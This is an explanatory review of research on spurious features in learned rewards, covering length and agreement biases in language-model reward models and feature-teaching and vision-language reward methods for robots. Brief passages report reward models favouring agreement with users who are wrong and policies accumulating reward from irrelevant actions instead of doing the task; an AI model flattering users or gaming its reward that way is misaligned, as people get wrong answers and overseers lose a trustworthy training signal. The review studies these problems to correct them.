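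Both corrections need examples of the alteration in advance, so an engineer has to know roughly what to look for. The study reports that they also helped with unseen variants, but it tested them only on benchmarks and left policy training to future work. During training, a policy may find a cue that was not in any of the calibration examples.

### When length or style is part of the goal

All these remedies assume that people do not care about the feature being removed, which is only partly true of length and style. A recipe needs its steps, and a user who asks why an answer is correct wants more than the answer. A method that removes all influence of length may also remove some of what people were judging, leaving a reward that is still misidentified because it undervalues detail people want.

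Reward models can favour agreement with the user even when the user is wrong. In the study by Fein and colleagues, one recent model chose the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user had suggested it, but also chose a wrong answer 58% of the time when the user had suggested that. The researchers tried to remove agreement by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to it and subtracting that component. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or some other benefit. The technique worked for length, where it was less risky. It cut the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same maths question from 0.076 to 0.007, and raised best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

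A cruder correction can do harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. They compared no penalty with penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), using four training runs each. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
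|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so the policy had probably not lost the knowledge. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes up words, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers. On this explanation, optimisation moved from one spurious feature, length, to another, confidence. The experiment used one small policy and penalties set by hand rather than estimated from the data, so it shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is typical.

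Spurious features can also be linked in less obvious ways, as with length and flattery. Among 14,375 answers to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other readers, those that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although flattery did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

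Length bias is hard to correct partly because the right length depends on the question. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published correction that removes the overall relationship between length and reward. Across a set of general requests, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, the four recent reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and for three of them the relationship was stronger than before the correction. On maths questions, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction, and one picked correct answers 3.6 percentage points less often than before.

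Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or removes too much, even if the tester knows every answer's true reward. In their proof, the test data, reward and correction stay the same, but the correction can improve the policy or make it worse depending on which language model training starts from. They recommend optimizing at least two different language models against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the models' answers.

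## The view that people should teach the relevant features

Crome used a language model to name the attributes that make an answer good. Several robotics researchers, including Andreea Bobu, Andi Peng and Anca Dragan, would rather get this information from people. They start from the fact that a comparison provides at most one bit of information. If the red and blue boxes differed in six ways and the annotator marked each difference as relevant or irrelevant, the marks could provide up to six more bits about what decided the choice.

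Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, reviewed over 100 papers and attribute many failures in robot learning to a mismatch of representations. A representation here is the set of features that someone uses to judge a task, $\phi_H$ for the human and $\phi_R$ for the robot. The robot's representation should include everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, take little human effort to learn, and be open to inspection. The first two requirements give a measure of alignment, written here in terms of the situation $s$ that both observe:

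$$\psi(\phi_R,\phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top\phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s)\rVert^2 - \lambda\,\dim(\phi_R)$$

$F$ is a linear map that reconstructs the person's features from the robot's, $\dim$ counts the robot's features, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each one. If the person judges boxes by size, a robot that represents both size and colour reconstructs the person's feature perfectly but incurs two penalties. Representing size alone is just as accurate and incurs only one, while representing colour alone fails on the large blue box. The sum runs over all possible situations. If it covered only the training pairs, colour would reconstruct size perfectly, so someone has to supply information about the missing situations.

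Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that more structured representations align better but always require more human effort. Methods differ in how they use that effort.

### Feature traces

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) consider a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until someone pushes the arm away. The robot has a short list of known features, such as height above the table, and estimates how well they can explain the push. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for feature traces. To give one, the person places the gripper where the missing feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance seems safe.

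A neural network $\phi$ then learns to give each state a value between 0 and 1. Earlier states in a trace should have higher values than later ones, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two states' values into a probability that they are in the right order. Training raises this probability for every pair of states within a trace. It also pushes the starting states of different traces towards equal values, and does the same for the final states. Ten traces of average length (39 states) provide 7,500 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its list, returns to the original push, and adjusts the feature's weight to account for it.

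Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested this on a physical arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL using a neural network, which received demonstrations containing more states than the traces did. On 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data. The IRL reward did not steadily improve with more demonstrations. One likely reason is that traces include states that a good demonstration avoids, such as those right above the laptop.

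Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were not significantly worse than the researchers' own, although a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were still more accurate than rewards learned by IRL from expert demonstrations. But the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach and supplied the corrections that set the weights.

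The method offers limited protection against spurious features. The robot asks for traces only when its known features fail to explain a correction. In the box example, colour explains every choice, so a robot that knew only about colour would never ask for a trace. A trace can also contain spurious correlations, since moving the gripper away from a laptop changes the position of every joint. For this reason, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together. They gave each network only one or the other, which meant selecting some of the relevant inputs by hand.

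A later extension, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then teaches the reward that combines them.

### Similarity queries

Some features, such as comfort, are hard to act out with a robot arm, and people can't always list the features they use. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. Someone who cares about size, shown a robot fetching a large red box, a large blue box and a small red box, would pair the two large ones. To match this answer, the representation has to place the trajectories with large boxes closer together than the two with red boxes. The query is informative only because one of the trajectories includes the large blue box.

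Let $d$ be the squared distance between two trajectories in the representation, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ the pair that the person chose, and $\xi_3$ the third trajectory. Each answer adds this to the training loss:

$$\max\big(d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_1,\xi_3) + \alpha,\,0\big) + \max\big(d(\xi_1,\xi_2) - d(\xi_2,\xi_3) + \alpha,\,0\big)$$

The loss is zero once the chosen pair is closer together, by at least $\alpha$, than either is to the third trajectory. The robot then learns a reward on top of this representation from ordinary comparisons. Similarity judgements are meant to be independent of what the person currently wants, so one representation could serve many tasks and users.

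Bobu, Liu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated answers. In the harder of two environments, 2,037 numbers described each arm trajectory, but only four features mattered. With 1,000 queries, SIRL's representation led to more accurate rewards than one trained on the same number of preference comparisons. With 100 queries, SIRL's representation was no better than an untrained network with random weights. The representations trained on preferences often did worse than the random network. The researchers suggest that these representations had picked up features that merely correlated with the training preferences, which made them a worse starting point than having no learned features.

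In a study with ten people and two relevant features, each participant answered 100 similarity queries and 100 preference queries. The representation trained on everyone's similarity answers predicted the true features with half the error of a random network. It also led to significantly more accurate rewards, even for a participant whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training. This suggests that other people could supply the similarity answers for a new user.

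The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled when two trajectories agreed on one feature and differed on the other, and the flat display made similarity look different from different angles. A better display could solve the second problem. The first is harder to avoid, because people must weigh the features against each other to decide which difference is larger, and that weighing may reflect the preferences the query is meant to leave out. The study also compared SIRL only with a random network, so it doesn't show that people's time is better spent on similarity queries than on ordinary comparisons.

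### Rankings that adjust a robot's vision

Both projects used positions and angles as inputs. Camera images contain many more features that could correlate with a goal by accident. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 preference rankings for one physical task took about a day. Its method, RAPL, uses rankings only to fine-tune a pretrained vision network, then computes the reward from that network with a fixed formula.

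A person ranks three videos $i$, $j$ and $k$ from best to worst. The method interprets this as a statement that $j$ is more similar to $i$ than $k$ is, and applies a Bradley–Terry formula to the distances:

$$P = \frac{\exp(-d(i,j))}{\exp(-d(i,j)) + \exp(-d(i,k))}$$

The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video with those of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The vision network measures how different two frames are. During policy training, the robot's video is matched in the same way with a video of preferred behaviour, and the reward for each frame is minus its share of the total difference.

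In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A policy trained on RAPL's reward, which used 150 rankings from a simulated person, succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. A policy trained on a standard reward model with the same rankings succeeded at most about 10% of the time, and doubling the number of rankings helped only slightly. Maps of what influenced the two networks showed that the standard one relied more on the robot arm and the background than RAPL's did. In a version of the task with irrelevant objects, RAPL's reward had a correlation of 0.61 with the true reward, compared with 0.26 for the standard model.

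This comparison somewhat favours RAPL, because its reward also uses ten videos of preferred behaviour that the standard reward model does not receive. Tian and colleagues provide better evidence by combining the same matching formula with other vision networks. These also led to success rates of at most about 10%, so the fine-tuned representation seems to matter.

On a physical arm, Tian and colleagues trained RAPL on 20 human rankings per task, had it label 200 further rankings, and used these to fine-tune an existing policy. The table shows how often the robot behaved as the user wanted in 15 trials:

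| | Before fine-tuning | Standard reward model, 20 rankings | Standard reward model, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | Human labels only, 100 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork gently, holding the handle | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials, but RAPL outperforms the standard model with equal data by more than that in all three tasks. In simulation, its reward also transferred to a different robot arm.

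RAPL makes better use of rankings but doesn't remove their ambiguity. A ranking of three videos provides at most about 2.6 bits of information and doesn't include the person's reasons for it. If every preferred video showed a red cup, the fine-tuned network could learn to separate the videos by colour.

### Asking about each feature

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask for the explanation directly. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. After choosing a mushroom, a person also says which colour they prefer, which smell, and so on. The reward is a sum of one term per feature, so each of these answers can train its own term:

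$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{example}} + \beta\, L_{\text{feature}}$$

Both parts are Bradley–Terry losses, the first for whole mushrooms and the second for single features. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 worked best.

The second idea is to learn from what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by colour and smell, a listener would normally infer that weight didn't matter. The program therefore swaps the weights of the two mushrooms and adds the new pair to the training data with the same preference. If someone names only one of six differences, the program can create up to 31 new pairs, one for each way of swapping one or more of the other five.

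This solves the box example. With weight $a$ on size and $b$ on colour, the original pair has probability $\sigma(a+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the annotator says "because it is larger", the program swaps the colours and adds a second pair, in which a large blue box is preferred to a small red one. This pair has probability $\sigma(a-b)$. For any value of $a$, the product of the two probabilities is highest when $b = 0$.

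When the answers were simulated, combining feature questions and swaps produced accurate rewards from fewer examples than either did alone, and ordinary comparisons did worst. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues also used people's descriptions of what they wanted from a flight, such as the fewest stops, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features. The method again needed fewer examples than ordinary comparisons, even though the descriptions were often untidy.

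A study with 36 participants tested the effort involved. One group only compared mushrooms, a second also answered the feature questions, and a third did both and described the important features. The third group's answers led to the most accurate rewards. The second group found the task harder than the first and took longer, but the third group did not. This is odd because the third group had more to do, and with 12 people in each group, chance differences between participants may explain it. The study is therefore weak evidence that explanations add no effort. Participants also worked from a reward function that the researchers gave them, so the results don't show how well people can explain their own preferences.

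### Reasons as directions

Swapping features requires a list of features whose values a program can exchange, which a camera image does not provide. ReCouPLe, the method of Hwang and colleagues, instead uses a reason written as a sentence, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed, pretrained text network converts the reason into a vector $c$ and the task description into a vector $g$. A trainable encoder converts a trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top g$.

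ReCouPLe splits the trajectory vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top c}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits accordingly into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top g$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top g$. Training combines three losses:

1. The reason loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss computed from $r_\parallel$ alone, so the part of the reward that matches the stated reason has to explain the choice.
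2. The consistency loss keeps the rest of the reward from explaining it. In the strict version, ReCouPLe-EC, the loss is $\left(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\right)^2$ for the two trajectories $A$ and $B$. The looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the preferred trajectory's advantage in $r_\parallel$ to exceed its advantage in $r_\perp$, and adds an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward.
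3. The ratio loss applies when $r_\parallel$ makes up more than a set share of the total size of the two parts. It prevents $r_\perp$ from disappearing, since that part may hold useful information about the task that the reason does not mention.

The main test was the colour swap with large and small cubes, across four simulated tasks. A standard reward model working from images ranked 0.833 of ordinary Pick pairs correctly, but only 0.167 after the swap. The table shows accuracy after the swap for all four tasks:

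| | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the larger cube in training | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Trained on one task, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Trained on two tasks, no reasons | 0.167 | 0.673 | – | – |
| Trained on two tasks, ReCouPLe-EC | 0.707 | 0.987 | – | – |
| Trained on four tasks, no reasons | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Trained on four tasks, reasons but no projection | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
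| Trained on four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

The larger cube is red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so a rule about size fits the pooled data but no single rule about colour does. Yet pooled training without reasons reached only 0.533 on Pick, probably because each task has its own vector $g$, which allows the reward model to favour red when picking and blue when pushing.

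In ReCouPLe, all the tasks share the reason vector $c$. Substituting the projection into the reward gives

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi^\top c)\,(c^\top g)}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

Changing the task changes only $c^\top g$. If $c^\top g$ has the same sign in every task, the same quantity $\phi^\top c$ has to explain the choices in all of them. Size can do this, but redness can't unless the encoder also detects which task its input comes from.

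On this explanation, the meaning of the sentence matters less than it seems to. The text network was trained on text, and none of the losses connects its vector for "larger" with large objects in an image. With a single task, the encoder could satisfy all three losses by putting colour along $c$. The method seems to need the same reason to recur across tasks with different spurious features, much as the invariance penalty needs sources with different correlations. The rise from 0.707 to 0.960 on Pick when two more tasks were added to training is consistent with this, although the amount of data also doubled.

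The row without projection shows how much the reasons contribute by themselves. Without projection, the reward model still learned to predict choices from $\phi^\top c$, but nothing stopped the rest of the reward from using colour. With two tasks, this brought Pick only to 0.290, but with four it accounted for more than half of the improvement over pooled training without reasons.

The benefit was smaller when the reward models received positions, sizes and colours as numbers instead of images. With four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.773 on Pick, against 0.707 for pooled training without reasons, and did slightly worse than pooled training on Pull. Removing the consistency and ratio losses lowered its average accuracy after the swap from 0.878 to 0.730, while accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often after the swap than those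 trained on the alternatives, especially in Pick and Pull.

Every pair in these tests came with the same reason. A second set of simulated tasks used several reasons, with background colour as the spurious feature. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, accuracy on a pushing task was 23.3% for the standard reward model and 79.3% for ReCouPLe-IC. On a version of the task with a wall, the figures were 11.3% and 90.0%. Transfer to a task not used in training, picking and placing an object, was weaker. ReCouPLe-EC ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly on that task, compared with 54.7% for pooled training without reasons.

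### Masks from instructions

An instruction can reveal what matters before anyone compares two trajectories. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair demonstrations with commands such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads the command and a description of the scene, and marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the state as relevant or not. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalizes any change in the reward:

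$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{s}\sum_{j} (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $\ell$ is the command, $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with noise added to number $j$. If colour is irrelevant in the box example, adding noise between 0 and 1 to it changes the reward by $|b|/2$ on average. The penalty therefore shrinks the weight on colour but not the weight on size. Unlike the invariance penalty, it works with a single source of data, because the language model identifies which features to ignore.

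If GPT-4o marks a relevant number as irrelevant, a penalty still lets strong evidence in the demonstrations outweigh the mistake. Setting every number it marks as irrelevant to zero would be simpler, but the reward would then lose the relevant number's information completely.

Commands can be ambiguous too. If the person says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. When several explanations fit, Masked IRL keeps all of them as training examples. In a task where a robot arm delivers a mug, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from demonstrations and language, while using up to 4.7 times less data.

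### Mapping new objects to old ones

A person who packs a paintbrush for an art class probably wants the robot to pack modelling clay next time. Amin and colleagues designed GIFT for this situation. When new objects appear, it changes the input to the learned reward and leaves the reward itself unchanged.

GPT-4o compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary robot trajectories in the same scenes and describes the intent behind the difference, such as "pack art supplies". It then uses this intent to map every new object either to an object from training or to a "distractor" category. For example, it maps clay to a paintbrush but treats a toothbrush as a distractor, even though a toothbrush is closer to a paintbrush in name and shape. If $f$ is this mapping and $R$ the learned reward, the robot scores a new trajectory $\xi'$ as $R(f(\xi'))$.

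Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. They measured the win rate, the share of trajectory pairs in which the reward is higher for the one the person prefers, with ties counting half. GIFT's win rate was 20% better than the next best method's on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up around a spill. The alternatives mapped objects by visual similarity, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it the intent.

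They also derive a bound on the error that the mapping introduces. Let $K$ be the similarity of two states under the inferred intent, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the reward of two states never differs by more than $L(1-K)$. Then

$$\left|R(f(\xi')) - R(\xi')\right| \le L\sum_t \big(1 - K(f(s'_t), s'_t)\big)$$

The bound gives little reassurance about new objects. Its left-hand side compares the mapped score with the learned reward's own score for those objects, which Amin and colleagues warn may be arbitrary. The bound doesn't limit the mapped score's distance from the true reward. The assumption is also very strong in their implementation, where $K$ is either 0 or 1, because the learned reward would already have to give two matched states exactly the same reward, which would make the mapping unnecessary.

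On a physical robot arm, GPT-4o inferred intents from real demonstrations of two of the tasks. Each method then scored sets of four candidate trajectories, one for each unseen object. GIFT favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone, as the person wanted. This shows that the inferred intents can be used to rank a few prepared options, which is much easier than training a policy that searches for high scores. GIFT also can't correct the reward's errors on the training objects, since it scores every new scene with the same reward.

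### Wrong, missing and assumed reasons

In the ReCouPLe experiments, a program generated all the reasons from the true reward, and in the cube tasks they were always right. Human annotators may sometimes name the wrong feature. In the box example, suppose that a share $q$ of the reasons name colour instead of size, and that the program swaps whatever feature the reason leaves out. Both kinds of swap produce the same pair, a large blue box and a small red one, but with opposite labels. The best fit is then $a - b = \ln((1-q)/q)$. If one reason in ten is wrong, this difference is 2.2, and the reward still favours the large blue box with a probability of 0.9. If most reasons name colour, the reward favours the small red one. Occasional mistakes therefore do limited damage, but if most annotators shared a misconception, the reward would be wrong, whereas plain comparisons would only have left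 it ambiguous.

Some unreliable answers may be detectable. In the study of feature traces, the people who taught best were more certain that the robot had learned the right feature, even before they saw the result. Bobu, Liu and colleagues noticed that some similarity queries took people longer than others, and suggest using response time to judge how much to trust an answer.

Differences in wording seem to matter less. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason in the cube tasks with 16 paraphrases, ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy on Pick with swapped colours rose from 0.820 to 0.867. People might also not need to explain every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was 0.783, compared with 0.540 for a standard reward model. These figures come from the experiments without images.

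A feature can also matter in some situations but not others. Distance from a laptop, for example, may matter when a mug is full but not when it is empty. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) learns a function for each feature that adjusts the feature's value based on the rest of the state, then combines the adjusted values into a reward. A mask that marks the laptop as relevant or irrelevant for a whole command can't express this dependence, though the reward network trained with the mask still could.

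When a language model supplies the reasons, its assumptions and those in its prompt enter the reward. GIFT's prompt tells GPT-4o to describe categories of objects rather than individual objects. This is a sensible guess about what most people want, but someone who wanted only their own paintbrush packed would find clay in the bag as well. Both intents produce the same demonstrations, so even a better language model could not reliably tell which one the person had. Amin and colleagues propose that the robot estimate its uncertainty about the intent and ask the user further questions, which GIFT does not yet do.

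## The view that large and varied training data will remove spurious features

GIFT and Masked IRL use a large pretrained model to decide which features matter, then compute the reward with a separate function. Other researchers have the pretrained model give the reward itself, and expect varied training data to remove coincidental correlations. A laboratory that owns only red mugs can't teach a reward model that colour is irrelevant, but a network pretrained on captioned pictures has seen mugs of every colour, and adding another laboratory's data on blue mugs will weaken any link between redness and success. With enough robots, rooms and tasks, only features that belong to the task should still correlate with success. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods for judging robots with pretrained models.

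### A similarity score as the reward

The simplest of these methods need no robot data. CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, converts a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its training placed pictures close to their captions. If $e_o$ is the embedding of the robot's camera image and $e_l$ that of the instruction, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

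$$r = \frac{e_l^\top e_o}{\lVert e_l\rVert\,\lVert e_o\rVert}$$

Engineers often add a multiple of this score to a sparse reward for completing the task.

The score reflects everything the picture and the sentence have in common. A robot arm beside an unpressed button already resembles "robot presses button", so the agent earns reward for keeping the arm there. In MARVL, Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant actions earned small but steady positive scores, which an agent can accumulate instead of doing the task. In a perfect run of a button-pressing task, the score often fell as the arm approached the button.

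Rocamonde and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023, goal-baseline regularization. The engineer writes a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "robot arm", and the reward depends on how far the image has moved along the line from this baseline to the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that embeddings have just three components:

| | Robot arm | Pressing | Background | Similarity to the goal | Position on the line |
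|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, "robot presses button" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Baseline, "robot arm" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Image of an unpressed button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Image of a pressed button, busy background | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.8 |

Plain similarity ranks the unpressed button higher, and the correction reverses the order. But the correction can only remove features that lie off the line. If captions about pressing usually accompany pictures of a hand near a button, the hand's nearness to the button lies partly along the line and still earns reward. Zhou and colleagues consider the correction too inflexible for complex tasks.

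Their own method corrects for camera viewpoint, because CLIP's embeddings of tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, grouped by viewpoint instead of by task. They fine-tuned CLIP on 500 images taken from several viewpoints. One encoder produces a code for the scene, another produces a code for the view, and a decoder combines them to reconstruct the scene of one image from the viewpoint of another. This works only if the first code describes the objects and the second describes the camera. After fine-tuning, the scene codes grouped by task. With further corrections, including a projection like the one above, the reward trained policies on eight Meta-World tasks about as well as a hand-written reward that used the simulator's internal state. The method therefore works well for a spurious feature that the researchers had already identified, but the results are weaker evidence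 that it generalizes, because the fine-tuning images and the test tasks both came from Meta-World.

In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard the scores of such frozen models as a rough prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress. Most newer methods therefore train the model on robot videos.

### One video, several instructions

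Most collections of robot videos contain almost only successes, so a reward model trained on them could do well by always giving the top score. Lee and colleagues built the RoboReward dataset to prevent this. They drew mainly on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations, taking at most 1,200 episodes from each collection in it. Each episode gets a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They then created failures from the successful videos.

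Counterfactual relabelling keeps the video and changes the instruction. A vision-language model first describes the video in detail. Language models then propose other instructions that the video would satisfy partly or not at all, and a final check rejects labels that don't fit. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot might get partial credit for the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf and no credit for the instruction to clean the pot.

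This makes appearance alone uninformative. If a video occurs once with a score of 5 and once with a score of 1, a model that ignores the instruction has to give the same answer $\hat r$ both times. Its average error is

$$\tfrac12\left(|5-\hat r| + |1-\hat r|\right) = 2$$

for any $\hat r$ between 1 and 5. No feature of the lighting, the room or the robot can reduce this error.

Clipping cuts the video short but keeps the instruction. The room, camera and robot are also the same in the clip and the full episode, so the model has to distinguish them by how far the robot got.

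Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without these additions. The table shows the average distance between predicted and correct scores (January 2026). RoboArena is a separate collection of trials on one type of robot, with natural failures and human scores.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipping | 1.075 | 0.813 |
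| Without clipping or relabelling | 1.450 | 0.797 |

All three versions included successful demonstrations from many robots, so this variety was not enough without labels that contradict the shortcut. However, the additions made no difference on natural failures. The failures in the rest of the benchmark came from the same relabelling and clipping procedure as the training data, although a person checked each test example.

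Neither technique would resolve the box example. Suppose every video shows a robot lifting a large red box or a small blue one. Relabelling gives the first video a low score for "pick up the small box", but a model that associates "large" with red and "small" with blue still predicts every label correctly. Only a video with a large blue box could correct this, so the training data would have to be varied enough to include one. Even that may not be enough. When Hwang and colleagues pooled cube tasks with opposite colours, their standard reward model still performed close to chance on one of them.

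The techniques may also introduce new shortcuts. Clips are shorter than full episodes, so length correlates with the score. Language models wrote the false instructions, so their style could reveal that they are false.

### Benchmark scores through 2026

RoboRewardBench is Lee and colleagues' test set of 2,831 scored episodes. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The table lists some of the 22 models they tested and some later results from *D&A* (2026). In the D&A method, a vision-language model describes an episode and assesses it in separate steps.

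| Model | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | January 2026 | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | January 2026 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B started | January 2026 | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | January 2026 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | January 2026 | 1.607 |
| Robometer | November 2026 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 with extra-high reasoning | November 2026 | 0.63 |
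| GPT-6 Astra with D&A | November 2026 | 0.63 |

General models have caught up with the specialist, but the best error fell by only 0.035 over ten months, while those models improved greatly. Some of the remaining error may come from mistakes in the labels, since only one annotator checked each episode.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that models may have been trained on them. D&A improved the scores of other recent models on a test set released with Robometer, but not the score of Gemini 4 Argon. It did improve Gemini 4 Argon's score on a new benchmark, and the researchers suspect that Google had trained the model on the older test set.

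Error also varies widely between sources, which averages don't show. In January 2026, GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one laboratory's episodes and 1.366 on another's. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.283 to 1.789. RoboReward 8B was more accurate than the model it started from on 19 of 23 sources, but on Austin VIOLA, one of the other four, the additional training raised the error from 0.700 to 1.200. Accuracy on one source therefore doesn't reliably carry over to another, but the sources differ in too many ways to show which feature is responsible.

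Individual mistakes suggest one possible spurious feature. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that slumped beside a drawer and left it closed, and 2 out of 5 to an arm that opened it. It also gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the gripper was still holding the monkey in the air. Its description of the failed drawer attempt had the fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model infers the usual outcome from partial evidence. If so, reaching for a handle would be a spurious feature, because in most robot videos the drawer opens next. Three examples can't establish this, and poor visual perception would also explain them.

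### Training a robot on the scores

Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that neither model had seen during training. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adjusted it for 6,000 steps with one reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Move the toy monkey onto the towel | Open the drawer |
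|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The general-purpose reward was useful in these tests, and the more accurate reward model produced the better policy. But the scene was simple and gave the robot little opportunity to complete the wrong task. When Luo and colleagues put a second drawer within reach, training on RoboReward-8B increased both successes and openings of the wrong drawer.

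### Comparisons and the problem of the clock

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used training data from over a million episodes on 21 robot platforms, as well as simulations and videos of people. They chose the data for variety in viewpoint, scene and robot rather than for quantity.

Demonstrations don't come with a score for every frame, so Robometer labels frame $t$ of a successful episode with $T$ frames as $t/T$, the fraction of the episode that has elapsed. These labels are easy to produce, but they make elapsed time a spurious feature. *UR-VC* (2026) describes two resulting errors. When a robot drops what it is holding, the label keeps rising while real progress falls. And if two robots have each half folded a towel after 10 seconds, but one finishes at 20 seconds and the other at 40, the same progress is labeled 0.5 in one video and 0.25 in the other.

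Robometer therefore also learns which of two videos better satisfies an instruction. The comparisons come from three sources:

- A success and a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. The failed attempt needs no score of its own.
- Two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The other video gets a progress label of zero throughout.
- A successful video and a version in which part of it runs backwards, which imitates a robot undoing its work.

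Every video is reduced to eight frames, so its length can't reveal its quality.

The March 2026 tests used 976 new episodes from three institutions. The episodes covered six embodiments (five kinds of robot, plus human hands), three of which were absent from the training data. The first column below is the correlation between a model's scores and time within successful videos. The second is Kendall's τ, which measures how well the final scores rank successes, partial successes and failures, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order.

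| | Correlation with time | Ranking of outcomes (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, RoboReward's training data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
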